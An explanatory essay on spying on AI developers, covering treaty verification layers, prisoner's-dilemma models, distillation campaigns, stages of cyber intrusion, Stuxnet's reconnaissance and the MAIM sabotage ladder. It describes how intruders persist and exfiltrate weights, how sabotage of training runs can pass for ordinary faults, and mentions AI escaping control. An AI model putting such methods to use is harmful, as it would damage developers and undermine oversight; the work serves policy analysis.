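# Espionage on AI developers as both treaty monitoring and theft

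## Restraint agreements on AI and the role of intelligence agencies

Espionage on AI developers is the secret collection of information from the companies and laboratories that build advanced AI systems. A government might do it to check whether a rival is keeping a promise to limit its AI programme, or to copy the rival's work and catch up, and the methods are largely the same for both purposes.

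Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to tell each other whenever a developer on their territory starts a large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for months on a new AI model. A security team at a developer in A then finds an implant, hidden software that gives an outsider lasting access, and traces it to B's intelligence service. The implant is on a machine that schedules work for the chips, so B could read the list of running jobs and compare it with A's declarations. B could also use it to reach the storage that holds the finished model and take a copy, or to prepare to sabotage the run. Sabotage is the threat at the centre of a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A's investigators may have no way to tell whether B was checking compliance or stealing the model, and B may have wanted to do both.

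### What an agreement would limit, and what a spy could take

A restraint agreement is a formal or tacit understanding between states, or between developers, to limit some AI development or deployment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect such agreements to prohibit two main things (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). These are data centres that break rules on size, location or networking, and training runs that are unlicensed or exceed a ceiling, probably set as a number of arithmetic operations. The largest training runs in 2024 took about 10^25 operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists more possible measures, including compulsory danger tests before wide release, a halt to work on any model that poses unmanageable risks, public disclosure of training compute, and limits on models built for military use. Developers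 can also bind themselves. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026.

As of December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits the development of advanced AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September. After a November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that understanding will work.

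AI developers have two kinds of property worth stealing, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of AI verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that no defence yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing the rules of behaviour trained into a model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, data recipes and research results that let a developer train better models. Because a better method gets more capability out of the same number of operations, a state that steals one can advance while staying under any limit on computation.

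Monitoring means collecting information about whether a party keeps an agreement. Verification is the judgement, based on monitoring and other evidence, of whether the party complies. Espionage is the secret collection of information that its holder has not agreed to share. An inspector who is invited to count chips is monitoring. An implant that copies the list of computing jobs is both monitoring and espionage, while one that copies only the model weights is only espionage. Usage in the field is looser. For example, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use "verification" for the whole process of assessing compliance, including monitoring.

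The monitoring state needs compliance evidence, which is information that makes it more or less likely that a violation occurred. The monitored state fears that collecting this evidence will also cause leakage, the escape of information useful to a rival. Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that would prove a state's good faith may also make it less safe.

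Monitoring is harder to separate from theft for AI than it was for some older weapons. Harack and colleagues point out that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no cooperative checks, since nobody could hide a fleet under construction. A data centre is also large, but its exterior reveals little about its use. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, as MIRI notes, so a government can always claim that its chips are only serving customers. To test that claim, an outsider needs to know what the chips are computing, and that information tends to be found close to the model's weights.

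### The prisoner's dilemma

The case for monitoring rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. In the table, A's score comes first and B's second, and higher scores are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A scores higher by racing in either case, and B can reason the same way, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. Game theorists call breaking a restraint agreement "defection". The scores are illustrative.

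Whether the AI race has this shape is disputed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, presents a model in which the answer depends on how dangerous racing is. Two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. F is the value of arriving first, and S is the value of arriving second. A country that holds back while its rival races still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer a loss c, which stands for catastrophic risks such as an AI that escapes control.

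A country that races against a restrained rival gains (0.5 − x)(F − S) in expected value but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the country is worse off racing, so mutual restraint is stable once both sides reach it. For example, if F = 10, S = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2 and each country expects 6 under mutual restraint. A lone racer expects 7 if c is 1, but only 5 if c is 3.

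The second situation, a coordination game, is more favourable to restraint, but each country still needs to watch its rival. If the rival races, both countries bear the cost c whether or not the other country races too, so racing in reply still gains 2. In every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that believes its rival will race wants to race as well. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more optimistic and hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison in its title. Even if they are right about the payoffs, a state would still need some assurance about the other side. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, holds that restraint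 is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

### Why repetition helps only if someone notices

AI programmes run for years and governments can revise their policy as they go, so a repeated game is closer to the real situation than a single choice, which leaves no room for retaliation. Suppose both states follow a grim trigger strategy, in which each shows restraint until the other races, then races for ever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. A patient state has a δ close to 1.

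A state that keeps the agreement collects 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). If a state cheats and its rival notices at once, the cheater collects 5 in the first round and 1 in each round afterwards, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ must be at least one half. Moderately patient states can therefore sustain restraint without a court or police force to enforce it.

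If the honest party never notices the cheating, the cheat collects 5 in every round instead of 3, so cheating is the better choice for any value of δ. The honest party collects 0 and would have done better to race. A state that suspects it is being cheated has a reason to leave the agreement, even if its rival has kept every promise.

Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a violation is detected only after four rounds of cheating, δ must be at least 0.84 for restraint to hold. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs to be reliable and to appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Restraint also depends on how likely detection is and on avoiding false alarms, in which a party that has kept the agreement is treated as having broken it. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm ends cooperation permanently.

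The argument is weaker when applied to AI because it requires an open-ended future. If both sides know which round is the last, each will race in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues stress that the arrival of AGI would end the game, possibly without warning. In their repeated version, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. If that chance is small, restraint can hold as long as restrained development also brings greater benefits in the meantime than an all-out race. If it is large, a state has less to lose from future punishment, and detecting a violation after AGI arrives is useless.

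### Why states would use their own agencies

One reason Baker and colleagues give for relying on national intelligence agencies to detect violations, rather than on international inspectors, is that the agencies already exist and have decades of practice. Inspectors need an agreement that admits them and an institution that hires and trains them. Another reason is that giving an international body the power to spy would expose every member to a new risk, whereas states already live with national spying.

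Harack and colleagues distinguish cooperative verification, in which the monitored state takes part, from unilateral verification, which needs nothing from it. An old arms-control term for unilateral methods is "national technical means". Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared imagery, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and tips from whistleblowers, and they mention that a state might have to use espionage to get another country's electricity-grid data. These methods still work when the monitored government starts obstructing inspectors, which is when the other side most wants to know what is going on.

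Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. States with weak intelligence services could get some of the benefit of other states' monitoring. In an agreement that included the United States and China, for example, a smaller member might reasonably assume that each would watch the other closely out of self-interest.

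### Intelligence as one of six layers

Baker and colleagues make intelligence a formal part of a scheme with six verification layers. They call the state being checked the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. The Verifier has four jobs: to confirm that the Prover trained and ran its declared models as claimed, to test whether those models comply with the rules, to account for all the work done in known data centres, and to find any hidden ones. A Prover that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever job the Verifier does worst. Each layer is meant to cover all four jobs and to be largely independent of the others, so that one layer's failure does not make the whole scheme fail.

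| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Clearest view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers the Verifier may not trust |
| Network taps | Vetted devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declarations | May fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
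| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up to the total | May fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, many sensors to make and install |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through narrow, non-public channels | Simple and nearly ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Staff interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
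| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Has precedents, may work unilaterally | More adversarial, harder for third parties to verify, effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues class the last three layers as personnel-based because all three rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. Development teams are usually large. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini. Each contributor is an insider, a person with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or plans. Secrets may become easier to keep as AI takes over more of the research, and a careful violator would tell only a few vetted people.

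One drawback of intelligence is that third parties have difficulty checking it. An agency that finds a violation often cannot publish its proof without exposing the source, so other members of the agreement have to take its word, even though they know it works for one of the rivals.

"Effectiveness unclear" reflects a disagreement among researchers. Baker and colleagues treat intelligence as a layer that could, if fully developed, verify compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful. They grant that hacking and intelligence operations can reveal important facts and help check for false or incomplete declarations, but they do not expect any service to have reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute. They rely on cooperative hardware checks for that. Their position seems safer for the third of the Verifier's jobs, accounting for all the work in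 known data centres, because a single blind spot is enough to hide a training run. Finding a hidden data centre is a more familiar task for spies, and one good source may be enough.

However, many of the hardware devices in the first three layers do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them today, but probably verifiable after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed before then would rely on people and spies more than its designers might like.

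Baker and colleagues do not list theft among the drawbacks of intelligence, even though they make confidentiality a basic requirement of verification. By confidentiality they mean, above all, protecting models, data and code from theft. They observe that national spying is already the status quo, which partly explains the omission, since an agreement would not create the danger. But an agreement would give each side another reason to break into the other's developers, and a side that was caught could defend the break-in as monitoring compliance.

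## What spies can learn and what it proves

How believable that defence would be depends partly on what the intruder took. Some of the information developers hold reveals a lot about compliance but gives a competitor almost nothing. The table assumes that the records are genuine and that the spy gets nothing else.

| Information | What it shows about compliance | What the taker gains |
|---|---|---|
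| Chip counts and power use | The most computation a site could have done | Almost no capability, though it helps in planning sabotage |
| Training schedules and logs | The date, length and size of each run | Little from a schedule, but detailed logs reveal settings, failures and fixes |
| Evaluation results | Whether a tested model crossed a limit on capability | Knowledge of what is achievable, with few hints on how |
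| Internal plans and messages | Whether managers meant to break the rules or hide something | Research priorities, and often the methods themselves |
| Research methods | Whether the developer uses a banned technique | Sometimes months of saved research |
| Source code | What the software can do, but not which runs took place | A working training system |
| Model weights | What the model can do, but little about how much computation produced it | The model itself |

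What an item proves also depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose it caps any training run at 10^25 operations, and a spy copies the weights of a finished model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Training a model with a trillion weights, all active on every token, would therefore take 9 × 10^24 operations on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is under the cap, or 9 × 10^25 on 15 trillion, which is over it. The file of weights is the same size in both cases. The spy could run the model and guess the amount of training from its performance, but better methods or data might also explain a good performance. If the agreement instead limited what models can do, the stolen weights would be close to the best evidence available.

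### One bit and a terabyte

Whether a developer broke the ceiling is a yes-or-no question, so the answer is one bit of information. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits.

The evidence behind the verdict is larger than one bit but still small. Any chip count up to a million fits in 20 bits. A power reading every minute for 90 days, at four bytes a reading, comes to about half a megabyte, or roughly one two-millionth of the model. In principle, a state could find out whether its rival kept a promise while learning hardly anything else. Some designers are trying to make this possible with inspection tools that reveal only a verdict.

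Unfortunately, a secret's size is a poor guide to its value. A 100-character sentence takes up 100 bytes, one ten-billionth of the space the weights need, but it can describe a training method that took a team months to find. The main idea that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published with its R1 model in January 2025 is about that short: reward the model when its final answer to a maths or coding problem is correct, and let it learn to reason on its own. A competitor who had heard this a year earlier could have skipped many failed experiments. Learning that a method does not work can be just as useful.

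The contrast also fails when an agreement limits capability. Whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon may be a yes-or-no question, but somebody has to question the model at length to answer it, preferably with its safeguards off. An outsider can do some of this as a customer if the model is on public sale. If the developer keeps it for internal use, a spy would have to get into the developer's systems or run a stolen copy. Leaked evaluation results would be a less damaging substitute, as long as the spy trusts that the developer tested the strongest version and tried hard to find dangerous abilities.

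### What a chip count can settle

A chip count is nearly useless to a competitor, but it can sometimes be enough to show whether a developer has complied. Suppose each chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second. A site with 1,000 chips performs at most 10^18 a second, so it would need at least 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to reach the ceiling of 10^25 operations. If the site opened two months ago, it cannot have broken the rule by itself, whatever its owner has been computing. Monitors can establish this without seeing the code, the data or the model.

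Monitors can check a count of chips against other evidence. A thousand chips that draw about a kilowatt each need a megawatt, and a power supply of that size is hard to hide from anyone who can see the grid connection. Monitors can also study satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment without taking any of the developer's secrets.

The calculation is less helpful for a large site. With 10,000 chips, the minimum time needed to break the rule drops to about 12 days. Such a site could have broken the rule many times in a year or spent the whole year serving customers, so the observer also needs some record of what the chips computed. A chip count covers only the sites the observer knows about. Counting chips also carries some risk for the monitored state, because a list of where the chips are and how much power they need would help a rival preparing to sabotage them.

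Even so, a limit on computation has a great advantage over a limit on algorithms. Computation needs physical equipment that takes up space, uses electricity and comes from a small number of suppliers. An algorithm leaves no comparable trace, so to establish that a developer is not using a forbidden training method, an observer would have to read its code or research notes, which also contain its permitted methods. A ban precise enough to enforce also has to describe the forbidden method, which reveals it to every signatory that hadn't thought of it.

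Limits on automated research, meaning the use of AI systems to do AI research, would be harder still to check from outside. AI agents designing a developer's next model run on the same chips and draw about as much power as the same number of agents writing software for customers. Many useful experiments are also far below any ceiling on the size of training runs. The agents' instructions and results would show whether they were doing AI research, but these contain the research itself, so a spy who copied them would also be stealing it.

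### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. To distill a rival's model, a company sends it large numbers of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without ever accessing the rival's weights. This fits the definition of espionage when the rival has refused to sell to the company and the company gets in through false accounts, even though every answer came from a product on general sale.

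Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell access to in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which yields a scoring system for training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

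Step-by-step reasoning is an attractive target because it is the most expensive capability to build, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Records of it also take up little space. If each exchange were 4,000 characters long, all 16 million would fill 64 gigabytes, about a sixteenth of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, ThePrint reported in September. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot simply be added. According to ThePrint, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed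 their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It lists six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say it has led to much shorter timelines and lower costs. They judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, but do not claim in their summary that the government ordered it.

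The Chinese embassy had already called a similar accusation "pure slander" after an April White House memo alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

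Large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and that other companies sometimes saw the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, which is consistent with the agencies' claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. How much the companies gained is less certain, because counts of exchanges measure only traffic, and a million repetitive answers may improve a model less than a thousand well-chosen ones. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls that limit their chip supply, so it has an interest in the conclusion that their progress came from other companies' work.

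A government would learn very little from this traffic about whether the United States was keeping a restraint agreement. Claude's answers show what a model on sale can do, but not how much computation went into it, whether its developer has a stronger model in reserve, or whether a hidden data centre exists. The main exception is a limit on deployment, such as a rule that released models must refuse certain requests, which an outsider can test by making those requests. That test may become less reliable, because the three agencies advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. A foreign government testing a model through disguised accounts might then underestimate it.

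Distillation can also mislead observers of the company that does it. Anthropic argues that outsiders mistake the resulting progress for home-grown innovation and conclude that export controls have failed. Under a ceiling on computation, if a developer released a model that looked too good for its declared training run, a rival might suspect a secret data centre when the developer had instead trained the model on several million answers from another company's model. Chip counts would still be relevant if, as Anthropic maintains, distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

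### Algorithms, data and the surprise of DeepSeek-R1

MAIM requires each state to notice in time that a rival is nearing dominance, and the proposal concentrates on computing power, chips and data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the easiest things to monitor may not be the best guide to progress, because algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could be equally important. According to the essay, a state watching only the hardware might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. It might also miss a powerful new architecture because no new buildings went up.

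DeepSeek-R1 is the essay's main example. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models had needed, and its developers credited this partly to advances in algorithms. AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at the model. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to warn them.

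Officials' public expressions of surprise are weak evidence of an intelligence failure. They may have been surprised because nobody warned them or because they did not read the warning, and what they said publicly doesn't show which. Part of the warning was available without spying, because DeepSeek had published a technical report on its earlier V3 model in December 2024. The report included the training cost of about $5.6 million that later attracted so much attention. Someone still had to read it and understand its implications, and an agency focused on stealing documents could have missed them just as easily.

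Sources also disagree about how far R1 supports the argument about algorithms. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. It cites OpenAI's statement to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

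However, their account lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. These two entries may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they cannot explain the original R1. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much of R1's performance came from distillation.

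The split may not matter much for monitoring. Clever algorithms and borrowed answers both improve a model without adding to the chip count. If either accounts for a large part of progress, a ceiling on computation limits capability less each year, even when everyone obeys it and inspectors count correctly. The parties could lower the ceiling to compensate, but they would need to know how quickly methods were improving, and developers keep much of that secret.

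### AI among other dual-use technologies

Checking compliance with an agreement on AI could expose secrets, as it could for earlier technologies. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), compared 24 military technologies to see why states managed to limit some and not others. Nearly all of them also had civilian uses, and two characteristics explained the different outcomes.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on whether military and civilian products look different, whether they are developed separately, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, monitoring requires more information. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When integration is high, supplying that information does more damage, because an inspector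 who comes to see one thing is likely to learn about many others that share its components or sit in the same place.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships: agreements that states checked through their own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: talks, but no agreement |

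Vaynman and Volpe use the missile case to show that a technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart. In 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and a proposed freeze failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets launched from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

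A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and by the 1980s armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons and that disclosing information through inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Civilian and military nuclear plants were also hard to tell apart, but inspecting one revealed little about the rest of a country's forces or industry, and states accepted inspectors.

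Vaynman and Volpe put AI with the anti-satellite weapons, in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that military and civilian AI systems are likely to look alike until someone examines their inner workings, and that states will balk at inspections because AI is becoming part of so many other systems. The record for this group covers only five technologies: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. Biotechnology is the only one with an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification procedure. Still, the argument fits limits on algorithms and automated research well, because an observer would need to see the research itself, and the same research could improve everything from translation to missile guidance.

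The forecast applies less clearly to a ceiling on computation, because it concerns military applications of AI and the study leaves out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of the technologies they excluded would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which is discouraging for limits on chips. But an observer can check a limit on quantity without deciding what anything is for. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the total tonnage of battleships, and a treaty could similarly cap the number of AI chips at a site, so that counting them would be enough to find a violation.

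A cap on all chips would have a serious drawback, because it would also restrict the hospitals, banks and software companies that rent them. States would probably prefer to limit only the largest training runs, but then an observer would again have to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones inside the same building.

Another weakness of the comparison with warships is that a data centre's list of jobs can't be seen from outside. Vaynman and Volpe count eight technologies for which states avoided the danger of disclosure by relying on their own intelligence instead of inspectors. This worked for battleships because their guns and armour were visible from outside the shipyard.

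## Cyber intrusion into AI developers

An intelligence service that wants to know what a developer's chips are computing usually has to get into the developer's network, and it does so in stages.

An intruder first gains entry by taking control of one account or machine, perhaps with a stolen password, an unrepaired software flaw, or an insider's help. That account or machine rarely gives access to anything important, so the intruder has to stay inside the network. Installing an implant or taking over more accounts keeps a restart or a changed password from ending the operation. The intruder then explores the network to find and read files. After that, the intruder can copy the files out or alter them.

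| Stage | Monitoring | Theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Staying inside | For as long as the agreement lasts | Until the copy is complete | Until the chosen moment |
| Reading | Job lists, plans, messages | Where the weights, code and research notes are | How the training run works and where it is fragile |
| Copying out | A few megabytes | Terabytes for weights, a page for a method | Technical descriptions |
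| Altering | Only to hide traces | Only to hide traces | Training data, weights, chip settings, cooling |

Monitoring and theft begin to differ at the reading stage, though less than the table suggests. An intruder looking for the list of computing jobs has to map the network, and so also learns where the developer stores its models. Intruders also tend to collect administrator rights as they go, and an account that can read the job list for every chip can often cancel the jobs.

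A cap on outgoing data can make a model much harder to steal while barely slowing a spy who only wants to check compliance, because model weights are far larger than the records that spy needs. If a developer limited data leaving the network that holds its weights to one megabit a second, half a megabyte of power readings would take four seconds to copy out, while a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. Anthropic announced a control of this kind in May 2025. Such a cap does little to protect algorithmic secrets, since a one-page description of a training method can be copied out as quickly as a job list.

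### The reconnaissance before Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, in about 2009 and 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making it. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012, relying largely on unnamed officials, that the two countries had first sent in a "beacon", a small program that took months to map how the plant's control computers worked and report back, and had sent the sabotage program later.

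The finished weapon reflected that preparation, since writing its trigger conditions required detailed knowledge of the plant. The security company Symantec found that one of its attack routines acted only on systems with at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) from a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer, and only if they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The routine then pushed the motors far above their normal speed and later almost stopped them.

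An arms inspector would have wanted much of the same information. The number of centrifuges, their connections and their speed help determine how much uranium a plant can enrich and to what level. If Iran's engineers had found the beacon in its first weeks, they would have seen a program that collected information and sent it back, but they could not have told from this whether the sender was estimating Iran's output or choosing which machines to break.

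### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025, cites Stuxnet as a model for what states might do to each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

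Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence before anyone else will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait for it to finish. They are able to do so, because hackers and insiders can damage a training run and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the building work. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state making a bid for dominance should already expect sabotage, even without a treaty.

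MAIM can be read as a tacit restraint agreement enforced by sabotage. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state that races against a restrained rival scores 5, and mutual restraint gives each side 3. Suppose the rival disables the project with probability p, leaving the racer with 0. Racing is then worth 5(1 − p), which is less than 3 once p is above 0.4. Unlike the threat to stop cooperating in later rounds, this threat can work in a single round, which is an advantage if the arrival of AGI would end the game. However, p is the chance of noticing the project in time multiplied by the chance that sabotage then works. If each is 60%, p is only 0.36 and racing is still the better choice. Better spying or better weapons would raise p and make the threat more effective.

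Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deliberately maintain this situation. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and would build them far from cities. They would prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects so that they would depend less on missiles. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which could spare data centres that only serve customers. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only a verdict. The proposal relies on both espionage and agreed verification. Critics dispute whether the espionage would be stabilising.

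Rivals are also supposed to share an understanding of how serious each action is, so that nobody misreads an attack. The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, shown here from mildest to most severe.

| Rung | Actions |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, staff devices and premises |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
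| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

The ladder classes the theft of weights as sabotage even though the owner still has the model, probably because a copy in a rival's hands ends a monopoly as surely as a failed training run does. But it puts spying on workplace messages on the lowest rung, and those messages often contain algorithmic secrets, which may be worth more over time than last year's weights.

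The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that an intruder had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed that the intruder had no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

### Can the target tell which rung the intruder is on?

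After finding an intruder, a developer can check which files the intruder opened and how much data left the network. A terabyte sent to an unknown address is good evidence of theft. Finding no record of such a transfer is weaker evidence that nothing was stolen, because an intruder with administrator rights may have deleted the record.

A developer can detect changes to a finished model fairly easily by comparing checksums, short numbers that are computed from a file and almost certainly change if anyone edits it. A model still in training changes at every step, so there is no correct version to compare it with. The developer could repeat part of the run from a saved copy, but large runs rarely give exactly the same result twice. Hendrycks and colleagues say this unpredictability helps the saboteur, because a hidden attack can pass for an ordinary fault.

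Ordinary faults often interrupt large training runs. Meta's report on its Llama 3 model (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. At that rate, a developer should expect around 54 in a week, and chance alone would often move the figure by seven or so. A saboteur who made failures 10% more frequent would add only five or six a week, which the developer probably wouldn't notice. Those extra failures would also do very little damage, since Meta kept its run productive more than 90% of the time despite the interruptions. Doubling the failure rate would do real damage, but the engineers would soon see that something was wrong, even if they blamed a bad batch of chips.

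Conversely, a developer that has just found a foreign implant may blame it for every unexplained crash, including crashes the intruder did not cause.

A target can therefore sometimes establish that an intruder has reached a higher rung, but seldom that it has stayed on the lowest one. The ladder ranks what intruders have done, while the target also has to worry about what they could do next. That worry is reasonable under MAIM, because a threat to disable a project at short notice is more credible if the attacker already has access. An intelligence service that is only reading a developer's systems now therefore has a reason to keep the means to alter them later.

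### RAND's security levels

How many intruders a developer has to worry about depends on its defences. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and physical break-ins. It defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
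|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on a priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

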